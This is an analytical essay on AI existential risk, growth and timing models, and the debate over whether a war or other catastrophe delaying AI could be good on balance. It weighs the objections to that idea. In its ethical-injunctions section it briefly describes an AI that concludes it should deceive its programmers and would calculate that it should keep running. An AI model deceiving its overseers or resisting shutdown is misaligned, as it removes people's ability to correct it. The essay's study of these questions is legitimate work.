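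Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. It counts against the claim that only the order of technologies matters, because two worlds that develop everything in the same order can have different chances of survival. It doesn't weaken the case for speeding up safety work in particular, which would reduce the hazard whatever happened to growth.

### Does the model apply to AI?

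When Aschenbrenner presented an early version in 2019, a forum member called riceissa asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years. Most discussions of AI treat the next 20 to 100 years as the important period, and in the model faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. The same happens in the example of the two dangerous centuries. After a hundred years, the slower world has a 90% chance of having survived and the faster one has an 86% chance, but only the faster one has been through the most dangerous stage.

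The same reader put Wei Dai's 2013 argument to Aschenbrenner. Dai argued that if safe AI needs more work than unsafe AI but receives less, slower growth allows more time for that imbalance to change. The growth model can't represent this argument because it treats AI as one of many possible sources of a smoothly changing risk, with no date on which somebody builds the decisive system and the race ends. If that date is 20 years away, there is also little time for rising wealth to change what people spend on safety. An economy that grows by 2% a year is only about 50% richer after 20 years.

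riceissa also compared technological development to drawing balls from an urn, an image that Bostrom had used. Some of the balls are black, meaning that the technology destroys whoever discovers it. Drawing the balls faster doesn't change how many are black. So why should faster growth lower the risk, and why wouldn't it make the dangerous years more dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this point in a later version of the model. In a passage quoted in 2PM's business article *Strategy* (2026), they concede that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total transition risk unchanged. If transition risk rises more than proportionally with the number of simultaneous experiments, faster growth increases transition risk. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is then finite, but still above zero if there is any state risk.

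A simple formula shows why. Suppose humanity must carry out a fixed number of experiments to reach safety. State risk is *s* a year, and *n* experiments a year add a yearly transition risk of *kn*<sup>2</sup>. The total risk per experiment is then *s*/*n* + *kn*, which is lowest when *n* is the square root of *s*/*k*. If transition risk at today's rate equals state risk, today's rate is the safest. If it is four times state risk, the safest rate is half of today's, and if it is a quarter of state risk, the safest rate is twice today's.

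In their December 2025 abstract, reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the risk-minimising growth rate as "typically positive" and write that it "may easily be high". A positive rate need not be faster than the present one. Someone who thinks that AI causes most of the yearly risk, and that haste greatly increases that risk, could accept this model and still want slower growth.

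Carl Shulman doubted that wealth was the right thing to model. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear defeat by their rivals, and that they may do so at any level of consumption. If people solved the problem of conflict and understood the risks well, they could have high consumption and very low existential risk. This objection is especially strong for AI, where companies and governments compete to be first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can make acceleration harmful.

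Jones modelled AI more directly. In an example that Clancy describes, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If doubling people's consumption always increases their well-being by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years. They would end up more than 50 times as rich, with a risk of about one in three that everyone dies first. If well-being has an upper limit, they should stop after four or five years, with incomes about 50% higher and a 4% risk. Jones meant the figures as an illustration, but they show how much the answer depends on what people would gain from being much richer. He also assumed that the danger lasts only as long as people use AI and that they can switch it off, which Yudkowsky would deny.

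### Bringing forward the end

Ord's essay on the value of advancing progress concerns a different assumption, about when human history ends. If a graph shows how good each year of that history is, advancing progress by one year moves everything that follows one year to the left. Whether this adds any value depends on whether the end of the graph moves too.

Suppose humanity has a thousand years left, this year is worth 1 unit, and the last year is worth 100. If people could skip to next year's level of progress and history still ended on the same date, they would lose a year worth 1 and gain one at the end worth 100. If history also ended a year earlier, they would lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. If people would have used the skipped year to prepare for a dangerous technology, history might end much sooner.

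Some possible ends to humanity have a date that progress doesn't change, such as when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. But if humanity ends because of its own technology, faster progress may bring that ending forward along with everything else. Ord argued that we know too little about this to say whether advancing progress is good or bad in the long run. He thought people should either learn more about how progress affects extinction or concentrate on which kinds of progress come first.

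Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one possible connection, since in their model faster progress can lower the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. Ord's argument shows how important that claim is. His argument applies to any general advance in technology, including a general advance in AI, and doesn't depend on how or when AI might become dangerous.

Ord noted that his argument doesn't show that humanity would be better off standing still. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that standing still might not even be possible. Institutions decay and populations shrink, so a society that stops advancing may soon decline, and a declining society is more vulnerable to natural disasters and to its existing weapons. This is a reason to prefer progress to stagnation, but it doesn't show that faster progress of every kind is better than progress that favours safety. The reader was unconvinced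 by the case for general progress but no longer thought it obviously wrong.

### What delay costs people now alive

All these arguments are mainly about humanity's long-term prospects, and in that context waiting for AI has only a small downside. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the state risk that accumulates during a delay against the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence. In this model, it is better to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's chances by more than that year's state risk lowers them.

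Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. If safety work removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile at about 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival would accept higher risks, so giving them better safety techniques might encourage them to go ahead too soon.

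In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom examined the question from the point of view of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. He compared building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on his 2014 book, shows that he had already seen that this perspective favours speed. He left the interests of future generations for later work, so the paper does not withdraw his argument in "Astronomical Waste" that those interests can justify very long delays.

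In the simplest version of his model, people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, they face only the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries and live for about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk of failure, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

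People can also delay the launch until it is safer. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, but safety work during that time reduces the risk of failure. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for several of Bostrom's cases. The paper gives 14.3 years for the last cell of the first row, but a commenter recalculated the results and found that it should be about 31.4.

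| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

In the middle row, people launch once the risk has fallen to just under 19%. With the same rate of safety progress in Binder's model, they would wait until it was below 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay is 8 months in the middle row and 29 years in Binder's model. The delay is longer in Binder's model because it considers humanity's survival, so the risk of waiting a year is the small chance that civilisation is destroyed in that time. For people now alive, the risk is their own chance of dying, which is 25 times as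 high in this example.

In Bostrom's more realistic versions of the model, people should usually wait longer if they value near years more than distant ones, and wait less if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. Giving priority to the worst-off also favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

He expected safety work to go fastest just after people have built a system capable of superintelligence, since researchers could then study the system itself. The best delay is therefore often a short pause at that point, from a few months to a few years. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice conflicts with Yudkowsky's hope in 2013 for extra decades before anyone can build such a system. It also assumes that a developer can finish a dangerous system and keep it under control while researchers study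 it.

### Catastrophes and pauses in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's figures can also be used to test the claim that a catastrophe could be good. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. If superintelligence would have saved most of them, a disaster that kills 500 million people and delays superintelligence by a decade could cause more deaths through the delay than it does directly. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered.

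But ignoring future generations doesn't always make the catastrophe bad. Suppose that developers would otherwise launch superintelligence immediately, and that a war kills 500 million of the world's 8 billion people and delays the launch by ten years, while safety work continues to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is 20%, the war lowers average life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 960. If the initial risk is 50%, the war raises it from 700 years to about 850, even counting the people it kills. This calculation favors the war by leaving out any damage to safety work and any other lasting effects. Still, the argument for a catastrophe can work without valuing future lives if the danger from AI is high enough and people are willing to add up gains and losses in this way.

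A deliberate pause would avoid the deaths of a war, but Bostrom listed many ways it could go wrong. Governments might ban civilian AI while their armed forces continued in secret. Computer hardware might improve so much during the pause that AI advanced dangerously fast afterwards. He also thought a pause might cause a recession and make people pessimistic, so that they saw the world as a struggle over limited resources and became more tribal and prone to conflict. This directly contradicts the hopes people have placed in an economic slump. He stressed that his analysis did not support any particular policy.

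### Objections to the timing model

Some commenters thought Bostrom had left out other ways to save the people now dying. One complained that he modelled the pace of AI safety in great detail but never estimated how likely medicine was to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom did include cases where the death rate falls before the launch. He also wrote that if people became confident of a 90% reduction in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The probability of such a breakthrough is therefore very important, but the paper does not estimate it.

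Another commenter suggested cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that doctors can later revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would be a good reason to take more time. He thought existing cryonic methods had a reasonable chance of already being good enough, but noted that hardly anyone used them.

The model also includes no outcome worse than death. The commenter cousin_it feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. If some failures are worse than death, a person who cares only about people now alive should accept much less risk than the simple calculation suggests.

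The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that life expectancy leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that some people also want their elderly parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. He had discussed concern for relatives in the paper and thought the effects might roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue needed a separate analysis.

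Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and said he thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that Bostrom presented the surgery comparison as simply correct, when it depends on a moral view Habryka considered obviously inadequate. Bostrom answered that he did not endorse this view all things considered. He saw it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thought it useful to work out each part's implications separately.

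Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial extinction risk of 20% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for about a thousand years.

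## Objections to making one good override all others

A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would slow AI research, but this is only one side effect, and the war could still be terrible in every other way. The claim that the war would be good on balance is much stronger, because the balance includes the people it would kill and the governments it would leave in power. Even someone who accepts that claim may deny that anyone is allowed to start the war, or to stand by when they could stop it.

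If differential technological progress is the only priority, a war that improves the order in which technologies arrive is automatically good on balance. It doesn't follow that anyone may start such a war, but people easily move from the first claim to the second. In 2011, when a LessWrong member wrote that a nuclear war would give people more time to think about AI, another promptly asked whether he thought it rational to cause a catastrophe.

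People can fail to prevent a war in very different ways. A diplomat might let peace talks collapse because he would welcome a delay to AI. A donor might give to AI safety research instead of a campaign against nuclear weapons. Both choices leave war slightly more likely, but few people would judge them alike. Yudkowsky's dilemma in 2013 was closer to the donor's, since he was only wondering whether to publicise his ideas for economic growth.

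### Rules against doing harm

Five years before that post, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (October 2008), Yudkowsky had argued that people should obey certain moral rules even when breaking them seems to do more good. His reason was that evolution has made human judgement unreliable on these questions. Some of our ancestors sincerely believed that they should take power for the good of the tribe, took it, and then used it for themselves. They left more descendants, so people today have inherited a tendency that can make seizing power look altruistic to them. He called this running on "corrupted hardware".

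A person with this flaw can't detect it by looking harder, because the mistaken conclusion looks true to them. Yudkowsky therefore proposed rules that sound contradictory, such as not murdering for the good of the tribe even when the murder would benefit the tribe.

Philosophers often test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one person into its path. In the example, the push is certain to work and nothing else will. Yudkowsky suggested replying that no human can ever be that certain, though he admitted this seemed to him a dodge. He also thought a well-designed AI, with no inherited tendency to be corrupted by power, might be right to sacrifice the one person. So he was still judging actions by their consequences, including the consequences of how people reason. A reader pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had discussed the idea at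 length. Hare thought a being with perfect knowledge and no bias could calculate what is best each time, while ordinary people should mostly live by simple rules.

In another essay that month, Yudkowsky called these rules "ethical injunctions". His second reason for them was that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons their planner never considered. He compared an injunction to a safety device that shuts down an unfinished AI if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI whose goals have gone wrong would probably calculate that it should keep running. For the same reason, he distrusted people who proposed to make full allowance for their own bias and then rob the bank anyway, since the allowance could be biased too.

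A calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that mass killing is the best option in one in a thousand of the situations where someone considers it. Suppose also that a careful thinker recognises 90% of those cases, but wrongly approves of killing in 5% of the others. When she concludes that mass killing is the best option, she is right less than 2% of the time.

A defender of the single-priority view could accept all these numbers and still favour the killing. On the earlier assumption of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a one-point rise in humanity's chances is worth 100 trillion lives, so even a 2% chance of that rise is worth about two trillion. That far exceeds half a billion deaths, provided the plan has no effect on humanity's chances in the other 98% of cases. The injunction still holds if mistaken plans tend to lower humanity's chances, or if people follow it without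 redoing the calculation in each case.

Yudkowsky was not sure that any rule should bind people in every situation. His hardest example was the sinking, during the Second World War, of a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water that Germany needed for its atomic research. A watchman discovered the saboteurs on board, and their leader, Knut Haukelid, told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. The watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank.

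Yudkowsky thought Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he could not bring himself to criticise the decision. The example is uncomfortably close to the argument for catastrophe, because the saboteurs knowingly killed innocent people to delay a dangerous technology. But they were at war with the government that wanted it, and they destroyed a specific shipment that its programme needed. Someone who hopes that a world war will help AI safety has no such target. If Yudkowsky was right about Germany, the example also suggests that even well-informed people can overestimate what such a sacrifice will achieve.

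Readers raised two lasting problems. One asked who decides which rules deserve this protection, since every ruler would want to include a rule against questioning their authority. Another asked whether the rules still hold as the stakes grow, for instance if killing one person would save 500. Believers in the single-priority view think trillions of lives are at stake, so a rule with an exception for saving enough lives would not restrain them.

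Christiano's position in 2014 was less worked out. He was uneasy about harming people already alive for the sake of the distant future, but he didn't claim that such harm would be ineffective. His unease would remain even if a plan were certain to work, so it is harder to answer than a prediction that the plan would fail. But it doesn't settle how large a benefit, if any, would justify the harm.

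### Plans that would fail anyway

By 2022 Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic about AI. On 1 April that year he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) described the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, so people should aim to die with more dignity, which he defined as raising the odds of survival, however low.

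He expected some readers to conclude that they should do anything that might help in such a desperate situation, and he tried to dissuade them. When someone proposes robbing a bank to help the poor, he wrote, some people immediately think of the cost of insurance, the loss of trust and the damage to the reputation of charity, while others count only the money that reaches the poor. He told this second group to stop trying to calculate consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He thought that in a field as unfamiliar as advanced AI, a plan that first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice.

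He wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He conceded that there might be something to argue about if breaking the rules really would save the world, but he saw no such option.

In the comments, one participant wanted to adopt unethical strategies if they improved the odds of success by even one in 100,000. Someone answered that most people can't estimate such small effects and often get even the direction wrong. Another participant thought it might be worth making human life much worse to secure the whole future, but obviously not to gain three more years.

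A third suggestion came from a commenter in a discussion about avoiding futures worse than extinction, who imagined a Third World War that would be "a great thing" because each side would destroy the other's data centres and chip factories. The reply was that this would bring only a brief delay compared with a future that might last billions of years.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Some opponents of AI regulation had claimed that anyone who truly feared extinction would have to support violence. He answered that violence by individuals would not prevent extinction. If an attack stopped one company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make the next discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argued, would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would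 still die slightly later. He compared such attacks to a parent killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which makes no more sense when the parent is more certain of the diagnosis.

He wanted an international law that would put the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of supervised data centres. He admitted that any law depends on force, but thought lawful force is different because people can learn the rules and avoid it by following them. As a last resort, governments would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, a proposal that had already caused a quarrel about nuclear risk in 2023.

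This argument is stronger against an attack on one company than against welcoming a war that would happen anyway, because a war could stop chip production for every company at once, and nobody would blame it on the people who fear AI. The value of the delay would then depend on how long it lasted and what people did with it. In 2013 Yudkowsky valued an extra 20 years because he hoped researchers would use them to complete a theory of safety. Someone who has lost that hope has much less reason to welcome a delay, unless governments use it to agree on a law.

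### Distrust of the calculation

Rules against killing do not settle whether a catastrophe would be good on balance, which depends partly on the size of the supposed benefit. Writing about charities in 2011, Karnofsky argued that people should not take large, rough estimates of this kind literally. Someone might multiply several guesses, find that a donation does a thousand times as much good as usual, and conclude that everyone should give to that charity. Karnofsky thought this person should combine the estimate with what they already knew, and let it change their mind less the less reliable it was.

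If both the earlier belief and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the combined value is

(*m*/*s*<sup>2</sup> + *e*/*r*<sup>2</sup>) / (1/*s*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *m* is what the person expected beforehand, *s* is how uncertain they were, *e* is the new estimate, and *r* is its typical error. Suppose that similar charities do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with an uncertainty of 1. A rough calculation for a new charity gives 100 units, with a typical error of 50. The combined value is only 1.04. With a typical error of 1, it would be 50.5. If the estimate were 1,000 units with a typical error of 500, the combined value would fall to 1.004.

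The same method can defeat the argument that a catastrophe would be good. In the earlier invented example, extra time for safety research raised the chance of a good future by four percentage points, or 400 trillion expected lives. Suppose the typical error in this figure is as large as the figure itself. Suppose also that, before hearing the argument, someone expected a disaster to have no effect on the number of future lives, give or take a billion. Combining the two estimates gives her an expected gain of about 2,500 lives, far fewer than the 500 million people the disaster kills.

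But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the earlier belief. Anyone who starts out so confident that events change the future by no more than a few billion lives has almost ruled out that extinction matters as much as Parfit thought. A defender of the single-priority view could reasonably reject that starting belief.

Suppose instead that she starts out expecting a war to leave humanity's chances unchanged, give or take one percentage point. Combining that expectation with the estimate of a four-point gain, which has an error of four points, gives a gain of about a quarter of a point. That is worth more than 20 trillion lives, so the war still seems good. If she had started out expecting a war to lower humanity's chances by half a point, the combined figure would be a loss of about a quarter of a point, and the war would seem bad.

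Karnofsky's method therefore doesn't refute the argument for catastrophe by itself. But it requires anyone who offers a clever account of how a war would help to state what they believed about wars before they heard that account. Tomasik's view that wars usually lead to more wars and Beckstead's fear of a less democratic world are reasons to start with a negative expectation. A single speculative argument about AI would have to be quite reliable to reverse that expectation.

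Often nobody can tell whether a disaster would raise or lower humanity's chances. If a one-percentage-point gain and a one-percentage-point loss are equally likely, the expected change is zero, and the disaster is bad because of the deaths it causes.

A person's probabilities will rarely balance exactly, and on the figures used earlier, 50.00025% confidence that a war's effect on the distant future is positive would be enough to outweigh half a billion deaths. But no evidence about a future war could justify that figure over 49.99975%, and a person who claims such precision is making it up. It would be more honest to give a range, such as 40% to 60%, which doesn't show whether the effects on the distant future would be good or bad overall. Some philosophers have proposed that in such cases people should set those effects aside and decide by the ones they can judge, such as the deaths a war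 would cause.

That proposal is controversial because it might also stop people from acting on weak but genuine evidence about the future. A believer in the single-priority view could also ask why people should favour the present when they don't know what the future holds. The best answer is that the deaths are a known harm, and anyone who asks others to accept a known harm should have some evidence that they will gain something from it.

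### Which technologies count as safe?

Someone who thinks only the order of technologies matters has to know which ones should come first. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about this, and that each side often thinks its answer is obvious. He gave five examples.

| Technology | Why it might be protective | Why it might be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack | They discourage other countries from attacking | They let one country devastate another |
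| A shield against missiles | It can stop an attack | A country that no longer fears retaliation may attack first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use them to influence people's thoughts |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could protect its own people and deny others the vaccine |
| Deliberate changes to the climate | They might limit global warming | They might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply |

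Nielsen thought vaccines were clearly protective on the whole, but he suspected that opinions about other technologies depend partly on what people happen to be worrying about. In 2002, when nanotechnology was the prominent fear, Bostrom could recommend superintelligence as a defence against it, which few people would do now.

Even work on AI safety is hard to classify. Nielsen thinks some of it has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. For example, safety researchers helped develop ways of training AI on human judgements, and these also made AI products much easier to sell. Such work brings both safety and danger closer, and nobody knows which it speeds up more.

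Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) traces the difficulty to a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that people can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen also doubts that control over AI is the main issue. He thinks the power AI gives its users matters most, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult. If he is right, humanity could still lose its future even if researchers make AI obedient in time.

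Choosing an order for all technologies can also be compared to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, and that market prices help people use it without gathering it in one place. A planner of technologies would face a worse version of this problem, because someone who misjudges a technology's long-term danger may not find out for decades, while a manufacturer who makes the wrong goods soon finds that nobody buys them.

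The comparison has limits, because a foundation that pays for vaccine research isn't planning the economy, and markets don't always make dangerous technology safe. Nielsen observes that markets improve safety quickly when the customer bears an obvious risk. After crashes ruined the reputation of the first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on other people. The chemicals that made refrigerators safer for their owners damaged the ozone layer, and governments had to intervene.

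Nielsen still wants society to give strong priority to protective technologies. He thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans (a lock that won't stop a determined burglar is still worth having), and he suggests that independent groups keep reassessing which technologies are safe. But he rejected prioritising protective technologies "absolutely", because he feared this would lead to a culture that put safety above everything else and suffered for it in the long run.

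People who weigh the order in which technologies arrive against other goods can tolerate mistakes about which technologies are protective, since they can change course when they learn more. Someone who accepts a war for the sake of that order can't undo the war. A war is also much less selective than a planner, because which technologies it slows depends on what it happens to destroy.

### Moral uncertainty and the people now alive

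Even if we knew that a catastrophe would improve humanity's chances, the single-priority view could still be wrong about how much this matters. A sensible person might give some credence to each of three views: that all possible future lives count equally, that duties to existing people come first, and that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the benefit.

Moral uncertainty does not automatically protect present people. If someone multiplies their credence in each view by the number of lives at stake on that view, the view with the largest numbers wins. A 1% credence in the first view, multiplied by 100 trillion lives, gives a trillion, which again far outweighs half a billion deaths. Bostrom once suggested instead imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain with each other. Delegates with 1% of the seats might secure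 more money for AI safety, which the others would not much mind, but they could hardly persuade the others to accept a war.

The parliament gives less precise answers than multiplication, since nobody knows exactly how the delegates would bargain. But it prevents any view from taking control merely because more would be at stake if that view were true.

How much a catastrophe would have to help also depends on whose lives count. With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 500 million would save more of them than it killed only if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than 6.25 percentage points. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count, the break-even point is 0.000005 percentage points, more than a million times lower. Someone who is very afraid of AI might believe that a war would lower the risk by six points, but other people could examine and dispute that claim, which they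 couldn't do for an effect a million times smaller.

### What present citizens would accept

In 2023 Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed basing government policy on the claims of people now alive. The usual argument about future generations holds that it is an overwhelming loss when future people never exist. Shulman and Thornley objected that, if so, governments should demand almost any sacrifice from the present generation for even the smallest reduction in existential risk. That could mean taking money from pensions, medicine and parks to build sealed underground colonies and to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on risky technologies. Voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley thought there were also moral objections to it.

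Shulman and Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing global catastrophes. Toby Ord had estimated a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% in a decade. Shulman and Thornley counted disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

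They then considered a set of measures, including research on AI safety, better protection against pandemics and steps to prevent nuclear war, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If these measures lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 180,000 American lives on average. Even at $7 million per life, a low figure among those American government departments use, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About $510 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth the money even if future generations and foreigners count for nothing.

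This approach gives nobody a reason to treat a nuclear war as a minor event. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one would permanently destroy humanity's potential at about 0.1%. People who care only about the long-term future will concentrate on the 0.1%, while a government that answers to present citizens has to worry about the whole 5%.

Shulman and Thornley also asked people who care about the distant future to commit themselves to this policy, both privately and publicly. They could still try to persuade others, and governments should pay for whatever citizens then want. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Without such a commitment, the public might fear that people with these views would sacrifice the present if they gained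 power, and anyone who publicly welcomes a catastrophe confirms that fear.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that put the future above everything. Shulman and Thornley reasoned that the best measures are cheap enough to pass the test and that further spending would achieve less and less. The claim might be false if only a very costly step, such as halting advanced AI worldwide, would prevent disaster. But the test would take that into account too. By the same calculation, a measure that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to the United States alone.

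A deeper objection is that a policy based on what present people are willing to pay may be unfair to future people, who have no vote. Slaves and foreigners have also suffered from decisions they had no say in. This is a good reason to give future people more weight than voters now give them, but it doesn't follow that their interests should override everyone else's, or that a small group may decide on their behalf that a war would be worthwhile.

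### Whose values decide?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised that small group as part of a broader attack on the study of existential risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom founded it. The approach combines the hope that technology will turn people into something better than human, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the distant future usually matters most. Each of these is a minority opinion. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers judged actions by their consequences alone, and utilitarians are only some of those. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and that the median age was in the early thirties.

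Cremer and Kemp objected that researchers had built unpopular values into the definition of existential catastrophe, not that such values must be wrong. If an existential catastrophe means losing humanity's potential, and that potential means the most advanced technology possible, then a peaceful and fair society that lasts a billion years without much new technology counts as a catastrophe, as does a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would not put the two in the same category.

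They also warned of "response risk", the danger that advice meant to prevent a catastrophe will itself do harm. The idea that a recession or war could be good is an extreme example, since people might tolerate a real disaster to avoid a speculative one. To reduce this risk, they recommended that researchers study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, state their moral assumptions openly, and let the public help judge which risks matter and what to do about them.

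Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the paper covered too many subjects, including expected value theory, democracy and specific estimates of risk. One of them read it as an argument against technological progress in general. He quoted its suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable to people who value virtue, freedom or equality, and objected that nearly half of all children would die in such a world. Another reader replied that opposing a particular technology, such as human-level AI, does not mean opposing all technology. For example, many places have banned their governments from using facial recognition without opposing computers.

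The argument from democracy also depends on what people would think after discussion. In the experiment by Schubert and his colleagues, 23% of participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers described a future much better than the present. Public deliberation might therefore give the distant future more weight than Cremer and Kemp expected. But the participants were comparing two disasters, and the researchers did not ask whether they would accept one to make the other less likely.

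## From 2023: nuclear war and AI accidents as possible brakes on AI

Before 2023, people discussed the idea that a catastrophe might help with AI mostly in forum comments about imaginary cases. In March 2023, Yudkowsky brought up the risk of nuclear war in a proposal to governments, published in Time magazine. In 2026, a series of accidents with AI systems tested the milder idea that a limited disaster could frighten people into slowing AI development.

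### What the Time article proposed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, had just published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would make superhuman AI safe in six months. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought safety could reasonably take at least half as long. He now wanted governments to deliberately provide extra decades for this work, having wondered in 2013 whether a weak economy might do so by accident.

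Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that do this work), track every GPU sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the limit over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. The same rules would apply to armed forces. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

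He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear war less than a breach of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction from AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also thought allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange if that was the only way to reduce the risk from large training runs.

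Yudkowsky was therefore accepting some risk of nuclear war to avoid what he considered a worse disaster. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would have no value in his plan. In the argument that a catastrophe could be good, a war helps by destroying chip factories and delaying research. In the Time article, the benefit comes from the halt, and a war is a harm that governments might have to accept to enforce it.

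### Did he prefer nuclear war?

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that would not stop AI research. The Time article contains no such threat. VICE argued more convincingly that the policy might lead to war between nuclear powers, because the United States and China were the countries most likely to build such data centres, and either would start a war by bombing the other's territory. VICE also objected that nuclear weapons already exist and people have seen what they do, while the AI Yudkowsky feared was very far from the language models of the time.

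Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he had meant conventional strikes, which countries should be ready to carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted countries to announce well in advance what would make them attack, because he thought both world wars had started through a lack of clarity about this. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten countries that had not signed its treaty.

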